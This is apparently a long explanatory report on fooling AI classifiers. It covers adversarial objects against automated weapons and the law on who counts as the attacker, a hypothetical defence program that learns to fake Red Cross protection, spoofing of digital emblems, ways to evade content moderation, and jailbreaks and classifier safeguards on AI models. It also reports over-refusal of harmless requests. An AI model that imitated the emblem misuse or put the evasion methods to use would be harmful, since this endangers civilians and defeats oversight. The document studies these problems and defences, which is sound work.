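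The turtle shows that such objects are possible, but not that an army could easily make one to fool a particular weapon. The MIT team could repeatedly test the classifier it chose, but an army may have no access to an enemy weapon's software, and the weapon may combine several sensors. Kwik notes that causing a specific error is harder than making a system generally less accurate.

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) bases a fictional massacre on the experiment. An army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with automatic guns. Its opponent, Beta, has a vendor give turtle figurines to people at the market. The guns classify the turtles as rifles and kill dozens of civilians, and the public outcry forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. This is planting, because Beta gave civilians the features of combatants without their knowledge.

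### Who answers for a misled weapon

The side that fires a weapon is normally the attacker, even if enemy deception makes the weapon miss. The attacker has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. If Beta merely used a countermeasure, those duties stayed with Alpha, which did not know what the turtles did.

Kwik's answer is that the party misleading a weapon becomes an attacker if it intends the resulting violence or could reasonably foresee it.

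| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Strike its owner's forces | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything other than the deceiver's forces | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not, though a broader view counts serious damage to the owner's military operations |

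Beta wanted civilians to die, so handing out the turtles was an attack on them. Even if Beta had only wanted the guns to waste ammunition, it would still have been the attacker, because anyone could foresee that the guns would fire at people carrying the turtles. Tampering with training data is less likely to count as an attack, since the deceiver may not know where or when the owner will use the system. A hidden trigger that the deceiver can activate at a chosen moment is more likely to count as one.

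A deceiver must take constant care to spare civilians, even when the deception isn't an attack. The test also doesn't remove the weapon owner's duty to monitor the weapon and guard against foreseeable and identifiable interference.

Kwik goes further here than the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, a hacker is responsible for strikes the hacker directs or intends. But if the hacker only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual seems to leave an attacker's duties with the owner. Kwik shifts those duties to the hacker because people often can't see a misleading pattern, so even a careful owner may be unable to prevent the harm.

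In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. If the state only knocks the missile off course, without choosing a new target, he thinks the side that fired it probably remains the attacker. He notes that electronic warfare is already making missiles miss in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

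The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about a defender who deflects a missile from an airfield, knowing that it will probably land in a nearby suburb. Boothby would ask whether the defender was directing the missile at something, and Kwik whether the harm was foreseeable. Kwik's test protects the suburb better because it requires the defender to weigh the danger to the people living there, but the defender may have only seconds to do so. Kwik accepts that it is difficult to specify how certain the harm must be, and that deflections with very uncertain results wouldn't make the defender an attacker.

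### Systems that learn to fake protection

Software might start imitating a protected body without anyone intending it, whereas people have to plan perfidy. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, consider programs that defend military networks. Developers can train such a program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns to repeat those that further a goal, such as fewer successful cyberattacks.

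A program that defends a military network might learn from past data that attackers tend to avoid systems belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Many such programs can create decoys that make one network look like another. One that can could learn to present the military network as the ICRC's because doing so reduced attacks. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible but don't report a case or an experiment.

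Using a protective emblem on a decoy computer network probably wouldn't be perfidy, which requires an intention to betray and harm to an adversary. It would arguably still breach the ban on misusing these emblems, even if no operator foresaw the misuse or the decoy fooled only a machine. Imitating an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if the program is purely defensive. Lawyers disagree about what counts as an emblem online. A copied red cross on a web page is a fairly clear case, but an internet address or a pattern of traffic is not.

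Kwik and Wiese suggest additional training that limits which signs, domains and addresses a program may imitate. A program that could no longer copy the ICRC's emblem might still learn to copy other features of the ICRC's network, so developers would have to check for more than the listed items.

### Emblems that machines can read

Since 1864 armies have used the red cross to mark what they must not attack, but it only works if someone sees it. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem for the servers and networks of hospitals and aid organisations. In 2022 hackers broke into servers that held the ICRC's data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people (Seydtaghia, *ICRC launches a digital emblem*). The new emblem is meant to mark digital assets, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, so it wouldn't have helped anyone identify the false convoy.

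The ICRC's digital emblem project entered what the organisation calls its operational phase in July 2026, but La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported that only a prototype existed and that the ICRC had not yet decided who would certify humanitarian bodies. Engineers are working on common standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose draft *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements* (2026) explains that validating an emblem may include checking that nobody has forged, stolen or tampered with it.

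*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for buildings and vehicles. A hospital would broadcast its position and a code by radar. An approaching weapon would compare the position with its own and check the code against a database. It would then send a radio signal to a tag at the hospital and abandon the attack if the tag replied. The hospital might get up to 30 seconds' warning.

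A plain radio code would be easier to copy than a painted cross, because anyone who recorded it could retransmit it from any number of vehicles. Hinck and colleagues therefore want digital certificates like those that identify websites. A trusted authority, perhaps the ICRC, would sign each certificate and could revoke it after misuse, or revoke all those held by an offending side. A forger would need the authority's secret key, but copying a genuine certificate is easy. The weapon would therefore also have to check that the certificate was issued for that location, or that its holder could answer a new question. Sending the question would reveal the approaching weapon, which armies may not accept.

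A valid certificate shows who issued it but not what is inside the building, so a hospital could obtain one honestly and later let soldiers store ammunition in the basement. Hinck and colleagues expect a digital emblem to be more tempting to misuse than a painted one, because it could stop an attack automatically. Misuse would also be harder to photograph, and an army might never learn that its drone had turned away. An enemy could also jam the signal, making a real hospital appear unmarked.

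Certificates do little for a soldier who has just been wounded or decided to surrender. For these soldiers, Hinck and colleagues suggest training weapons to recognise postures and movements, but acknowledge that fighters could learn to imitate whatever the software associates with injury. They also suggest fitting every portable weapon in the world with a radio tag and treating anyone without a tag as protected. A fighter could then gain protection by removing the tag from his rifle.

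## Judging harmful posts

Anyone with a social media account can reword a post, whereas faking a medical convoy takes engineers and a budget. Platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, so automated systems make many removal decisions.

### What the rules forbid

Meta's *Hateful conduct*, a rule for Facebook and Instagram, bans slurs and dehumanising speech, along with serious insults and calls for exclusion that target people for characteristics such as race or religion. It allows people to repeat a slur to condemn or report on it, or to use it about themselves "in an empowering way".

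"Queer" was long an insult for gay people, but many now use it with pride. Suppose a stranger writes to a gay man, "Nobody wants a queer like you here." The man then posts, "Someone just told me nobody wants a queer like me here." A week later he writes, "Ten years out and still a proud queer." The stranger's post is an attack, but the man's first post quotes the slur to condemn it, and his second reclaims it. Under Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies*, the man's posts may stay up if his intention is clear, but Meta may remove them if it isn't.

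Whether a post is hateful depends on who is speaking, about whom and why. The same words can be harmful in one case and harmless in another. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send it to a 13-year-old as part of grooming, while the child's older sibling might send it about a surprise present. A system that sees only the message would judge both cases the same way, so it would get one of them wrong.

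Whether a post is incitement also depends on what it is likely to cause. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, considered two posts about transgender people in its *Multiple Case Decision*. A majority found that neither post created a likely or imminent risk of incitement to violence. The same words could carry more risk if their author posted them to an angry crowd.

Images of child sexual abuse are different, because posting one is a crime almost regardless of who does it or why. The difficult questions are about the image itself, such as whether the person in it is underage.

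Some rules don't depend on context. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for advertisements bars advertisers from using slurs "in any context". Moderators can enforce that rule with a list of slurs almost as directly as police enforce a speed limit with a radar gun.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

A word list flags any post that contains a listed word. If "queer" is on the list, it flags all three posts in the example but misses a post saying that immigrants belong in a zoo.

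A text classifier learns from posts that people have labelled and gives each new post a score. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores how "toxic" a text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and will close at the end of 2026. Perspective scores a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, and its users choose the threshold.

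Many platforms are turning to language models instead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual arrangement. The system joins an instruction, the written policy and the post into one input, and the model estimates

*P*(violation | instruction, policy, post).

The system flags the post if this probability exceeds a threshold. The input can also include the account name, and the model can give reasons with its answer. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out that a platform can change its rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. The platform can also add examples. In an experiment in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model received ten labelled posts for each forbidden category and ten safe ones for contrast.

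All three methods rely on correlated features. A language model can use many more of them than a word list can, including how the words in a post relate to one another, but it is still limited to what the platform includes in the input.

### Fingerprints of known images

Platforms can also compare an image with a database of material that people have already judged, using a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the image. The simplest fingerprints change completely if one pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Others are designed to change only slightly when the image changes slightly. One basic method shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, giving a code of 64 binary digits. The system might report a match if two codes differ in at most five digits.

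A match shows only that an image is a copy of a known one. The person who examined the original decided whether it was illegal, and could take as much time as the case needed. Recognising a copy is much easier for a machine than deciding whether an unfamiliar image is illegal. Platforms can also share the codes used for matching without sharing the images.

Database matching misses new images, however obviously illegal, because they have no entry. If a reviewer wrongly listed a harmless picture, every platform using the database would repeat the mistake. Matching also doesn't check the rest of the post. This matters little for images of child sexual abuse, where the reviewer's judgement applies to nearly every copy, but more for a terrorist group's video, which a recruiter and a journalist might both post.

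People evade fingerprinting by altering an image enough to change its code while keeping the picture recognisable. A platform can respond by accepting looser matches, but it will then flag more unrelated images. If one unrelated image in a million matched by chance, a platform that checked a billion images would get about 1,000 false alarms. Somebody could in principle also plant a match on a victim by altering a harmless image until its code matched a forbidden one and sending it to them.

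### Harmless lookalikes and hate without slurs

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 3,728 short test posts built to find out what classifiers respond to. Many come in near-identical pairs, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". Five people labelled each post, and the set includes only those that at least four labelled as intended. Three of the 29 tests closely match the posts about the gay man.

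| Post | Status | Closest HateCheck test | Share Perspective classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's attack | Hateful | Hate expressed with a slur | 66.0% |
| The man's quotation | Not hateful | Denunciations that quote hate | 15.6% |
| The man's reclaimed use | Not hateful | Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% |

Perspective flagged a larger share of posts denouncing hate than of posts using slurs to attack people. SiftNinja, another commercial service, correctly left 79.8% of the denunciations unflagged, but only because it flagged so few posts overall. It caught 7.9% of posts that openly expressed hatred or disgust for a group.

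Classifiers that depend on familiar words also miss hate that avoids them. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful posts in a collection of long, mostly explicit comments, but 75% in a collection of implicit hate. A machine wrote part of the second collection, so implicitness may not explain the whole difference. Google's Natural Language service made the opposite error, flagging 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were false alarms.

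Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, compared older and newer methods on the same cases in eleven languages. They used harmless posts that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, and hateful posts without slurs or swearing. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are recent language models trained to detect unsafe text.

| System | Harmless English posts flagged | Hateful English posts missed | Ranking score, English | Ranking score, Hindi in Latin script |
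|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Trained classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | | | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The ranking score is the chance that a system rates a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The word list and the native speakers don't give ratings, so their score is the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and their accuracy on harmless ones. PolyGuard's score shows that its low miss rate isn't just the result of flagging many posts.

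The false alarm rates would be far lower on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose harmless posts that are easy to mistake for hate. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are also meant mainly for checking requests to AI models. Even so, the newer systems were much better than the older ones at telling hateful English posts from harmless ones. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, the newer systems did little better than guessing.

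### Disguised posts

The tests so far used posts whose authors weren't trying to get past a classifier. Authors who are trying can conceal harmful content by changing spellings or using coded words, or mimic a harmless post by adding innocuous padding.

*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested such changes on seven hate-speech classifiers. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most hateful posts and most of its flags are right. Five of the classifiers treated words as units. Altering the boundaries between words and adding one friendly word reduced their scores from between 0.36 and 0.79 to almost zero. The scores of the other two, which worked with sequences of letters, fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

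Padding a hateful post with friendly words works because a classifier may weigh them against the hateful ones, although kind words don't cancel an insult. The reverse error also occurred when adding a swear word to "You are great" raised Perspective's toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82.

Developers can repair particular weaknesses. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the classifiers on altered posts, and most recovered nearly all their accuracy against padding. Perspective had also improved. In 2017, other researchers altered an insulting sentence so that it scored 0.20. A year later, the same altered sentence scored 0.94, but the newer method reduced its score to 0.35.

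Current language models cope much better with disguised spelling. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, making 700 items. Seven language models mostly still recognised statements with altered spellings. Coded words escaped detection more often, but their meaning was also harder to recover. The researchers also used language models to test whether the meaning could be recovered, so the result is only indirect evidence of what human readers would understand.

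People call this kind of wording "algospeak" because its users want other people to understand it but algorithms to miss it. A familiar example is "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, to find coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models were right on 79% to 82% of the posts, and on 83% to 84% when the researchers gave them a list of the ways people disguise meaning. Older trained classifiers were right on about 68%. The models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews, where they were right on 55% to 72% without the list and 63% to 81% with it.

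These figures measure whether a model detects a code, not whether it can identify a harmful post. Firoozfar and colleagues warn against automatically removing posts because they contain a code, since vulnerable people use codes too.

### Why codes spread and wear out

A code is useful only if its intended readers know it. As more people learn it, moderators learn it too, and it appears in more of the text used to train classifiers. Its users then have a reason to switch to another.

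Suppose 10,000 posts a week contain the word "lemons", and in 100 of them it is code for an illegal drug. Before the platform learns the code, it misses all 100. If it adds "lemons" to a word list, it catches them but also flags 9,900 posts about fruit. A model that uses the surrounding words might catch 90 of the 100 and flag only 1% of the rest, but those 99 false alarms would still be slightly more than half of its flags. If the sellers then switch to "buttons", the platform misses their posts again, and every post it flags for "lemons" is a false alarm until somebody updates the model.

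Updating a classifier makes its accuracy harder to measure. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of the changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of texts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. A fall in a platform's toxicity score could therefore mean that its users had become more polite, that they had found new coded language, or that the classifier had changed.

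Legitimate speakers also use codes. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes Chinese political activists replacing censored words with others that sound the same. Fillies and colleagues cite a study that collected 70 examples of algospeak by interviewing online content creators. Someone writing about a friend's suicide may choose "unalive" because they expect the platform to hide a post that uses the ordinary word.

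A code word becomes weaker evidence of harm when people use it for harmless purposes too. If only people who encouraged suicide wrote "unalive", the word would be a good proxy for such posts. Once bereaved people also use it, a classifier that relies on the word will flag their posts, and they may switch to another spelling. Unlike a drug seller, who is hiding a real violation, they are trying to avoid being flagged by mistake. They are like the qualified applicant who has to raise a score only because the designer moved the cutoff.

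### Dialect

Some people trigger a classifier just by writing as they normally do. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a similar disparity in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

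A higher flagging rate doesn't prove that a classifier makes more false alarms, since the tweets may differ in content as well as dialect. But Sap and colleagues also found that people were significantly less likely to label the same tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so at least part of the difference in flagging rates came from how people had labelled the training data.

In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on these annotators' labels would tend to flag Black users' harmless posts and miss attacks on them, and changing its threshold would not fix both errors.

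Better training can help. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic language while relying less on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English and hardly affected overall performance. But Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, still found the problem in most of the widely used tools tested, on text from YouTube, Twitter and interviews.

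Slang can have the same effect. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found that two classifiers rated some queer slang as toxic, apparently because they gave a word its mainstream insulting sense when the speaker meant it as praise.

### Whether context narrows the gap

The optimistic view is that these are mostly failures of older methods. A language model can recognise when a post quotes a slur to condemn it, and can follow a written policy that allows such posts. The English results in Sabadin and colleagues' comparison support this view. Across nine languages, the average ranking score was 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the larger one.

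*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that models given a written policy are not yet stable enough to guarantee that they will apply it. One reason is that a model can mistake text in a post for an instruction.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model moderators on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. It compared the models' answers with the majority view of annotators from the targeted group, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and did worst on the slur against Black people. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the models beat that, and only when the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

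Definitions didn't always help the models distinguish reclaimed language from derogatory language. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, much as if the researchers had raised its threshold for flagging posts.

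Chance and Chang used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these results don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. The annotators also often disagreed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the labels, measured agreement within each group at between 0.06 and 0.21 on a similar scale. The majority was often narrow, so even a very good model might not agree closely with it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that it is unclear how many members of a group must find a use harmful before it counts as harmful.

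The two views rest partly on different kinds of post. HateCheck contains only posts whose status is clear from the text. Sabadin and colleagues took their cases from it and its versions in other languages, and the larger models narrowed the gap in nine of the eleven languages. Many posts with reclaimed slurs don't show whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets. The annotators answered on the assumption that the author did, which a platform often can't know. A better model can make fuller use of the text, but it can't determine the author's group if the post doesn't show it.

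A platform could supply more context, such as the author's profile and earlier messages. That would help with the message about keeping chats from a child's mother, since a long exchange between siblings looks different from a stranger's first approach. But the platform would have to analyse many ordinary private conversations to find the few harmful ones. Profiles are also easy to fake. An adult who wants to groom a child can register as a 14-year-old, and someone using a slur as an attack can claim to belong to the group it targets.

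## Judging harmful requests to AI models

A hateful post does its harm when other people read it. A request to an AI model is usually private, and any harm comes later, when the user acts on the answer. Before then, the provider (the company that runs the model) has to decide whether to answer, usually without knowing who is asking.

### What makes a request harmful

Suppose three people ask a model, in exactly the same words, how much of a certain poison would kill an adult. One is a nurse whose patient has swallowed some, another is a novelist planning a murder scene, and the third means to poison his uncle.

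If the asker's intention makes a request harmful, only the poisoner's request is harmful. Most people would make this moral judgment, but the wording of the three requests doesn't reveal the difference. A system that reads only the words will either refuse the nurse and the novelist or help the poisoner. A bad intention also doesn't seem to be enough to make a request harmful. If the poisoner asked for the times of buses to his uncle's village as part of the same plan, hardly anyone would want the model to withhold them.

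A provider could instead consider what people who send those words are likely to do with the answer. That likelihood depends on everyone who asks, so the three requests have the same status. As with false white flags, the best policy depends on how common the dishonest cases are. If helping a poisoner is 1,000 times as bad as refusing an honest person, answering is better when fewer than about one asker in 1,000 is a poisoner. The same reasoning can justify refusing a question that almost everybody asks honestly. If the answer could help somebody make a biological weapon, and that were a billion times as bad as a wrongful refusal, one malicious asker in 100 million would be enough to justify refusing everyone.

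The danger might also lie in how much the answer itself would help anyone who wanted to do harm. A lethal dose printed in many reference books gives a poisoner little he couldn't already find, but detailed instructions for making the poison might help him a great deal.

| What makes a request harmful | Status of the three requests | What the provider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's intention | Only the poisoner's is harmful | What each person plans to do |
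| The likely use | All the same, and harmless if very few askers are poisoners | Who sends these words, and why |
| The danger of the answer | All the same, and harmless if the answer adds little | What the answer would enable someone to do |

These criteria also affect how testers count errors. If a model gives the poisoner a figure from a standard handbook, testers who judge by intention will count an error, but those who judge by the danger of the answer may not.

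The poison question is a dual-use request, meaning its answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Biology has many such requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic components of snake venom.

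### How a provider decides

Part of the decision about whether to answer a request happens inside the model. During training, developers reward it for refusing some requests and answering others, so it learns to refuse the same way it learns to write any other reply.

Many providers add separate classifiers, usually smaller models with no other task. A classifier that reads the request can stop it before the main model starts work, but it must predict what the answer would contain. One that reads the answer can assess the actual content, but it may misclassify an answer that makes sense only alongside the question. A classifier can also read the whole conversation, which takes more computation.

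A flagged request isn't always refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that after Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answered instead. Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. As a result, some users whose harmless requests were flagged by mistake got a slightly worse answer, while others got no answer.

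### Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from using universal jailbreaks to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

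The system starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and software creates variations by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks. The developers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

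Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but in none of them had a participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use.

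Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so chemists would notice a larger increase than the average.

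The contest with the prototype also showed how people exploit a proxy. Anthropic couldn't directly measure how useful an answer would be to a weapon-maker, so a language model compared each answer with a list of expected details. Many of the most successful entrants scored points with very long answers that happened to include enough of those details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these entrants had mainly exploited the grading, and that many of the high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than an unprotected model's.

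### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. Some harmful answers look innocent unless they are read with the request. The new system therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the request.

Reading both takes more computation, so the final design first screens conversations with a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores. Because the probe only selects conversations for further checking, it can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

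In the comparison below, a method counts as a serious weakness if it got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Costs are relative to the older design.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Rate per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
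| Exchange classifier alone | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new design clearly uses much less computation, but its gain in security is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Refusals also fell by less than the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points would suggest. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design in the same way as the others, it refused only 0.073% of requests.

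No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two exchange classifiers, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system refuses one request in 2,000. Suppose one request in 100,000 (an invented figure) really is for help with such weapons. Even if the system caught every one, 49 of every 50 refusals would be false alarms. That might still be acceptable, because the other refusal would deny help to someone seeking such a weapon.

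### Refusing harmless requests

Early safety training made some models refuse requests because of a single alarming word. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones for contrast. A typical harmless prompt asks how to "kill" a process on a computer. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. OR-Bench, a 2024 test with 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't, found that models which refused more of the truly harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. One would expect this pattern if developers had mostly been moving the threshold for refusal.

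Recent models do much better. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that three Claude models from 2025 refused between 0.05% and 0.23% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Anthropic describes the rate for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, as among the lowest of any recent model. Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

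These figures describe the models' own refusals. Separate classifiers can be much stricter, as Fable 5's were. When Anthropic released the model, it blocked almost all biology questions because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It chose this over delaying the release for weeks or months to improve the classifier. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. The remaining sessions probably included most of what biologists wanted to do.

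Security specialists had similar complaints. In cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researcher Matt Suiche describes a filter that seemed to react to keywords. Even asking for secure code, which is good programming practice, could trigger it. Suiche still thought it more acceptable to start with a filter that was too strict and loosen it later than to start with one that was too loose.

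In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Clinical questions became easier to ask, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The nurse's question about a lethal dose is both clinical and toxicological, so either model could end up answering it.

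Anthropic also keeps a "safety margin" of requests that its classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. Judged by the asker's intention, nearly all of these blocks are false alarms, but Anthropic chose to have them. It widened the margin for cybersecurity in the later Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

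A filter can be narrower if it is hidden. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's apology for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Anthropic had hidden them because it could then target them more precisely, with very few false alarms. Users can work around a safeguard more easily when they can see that it has acted, so Anthropic expected visible safeguards to have to be broader. Revealing the safeguards hurt honest users by making the safeguards stricter, although it also let those users see when a decision had gone against them and report it. This differs from the earlier example of secret cutoffs, where secrecy could hurt qualified people who guessed wrong.

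### Limiting the answer

People can disguise a harmful purpose as a legitimate one or divide it across several requests. Disguise often makes the model's answers less accurate, so a person who gets past the filter may get worse help. Cunningham and colleagues tried two methods of disguising questions on a hard science test, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

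*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much a refusal can depend on wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge what the user seemed to want, and the wording was its main evidence of that.

For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI switched to judging whether the answer would be harmful. This "safe-completion" training teaches the model to be as useful as it can without giving a harmful answer. The model may answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. Under OpenAI's policy on illegal activity, the test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or help with fixing problems.

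During the last stage of training, each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

To illustrate with invented scores, an answer to the poison question that gave an exact dose and explained how to give it unnoticed might be fully helpful but completely unsafe, and score 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An answer that explained how dangerous the poison is, what symptoms it causes and where to get urgent help might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Since helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of zero, the model learns to look for the most useful answer that is still safe.

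Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. They gave both models about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well as the other on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more useful, by over one point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model just refused.

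Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On biological dangers, 15% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

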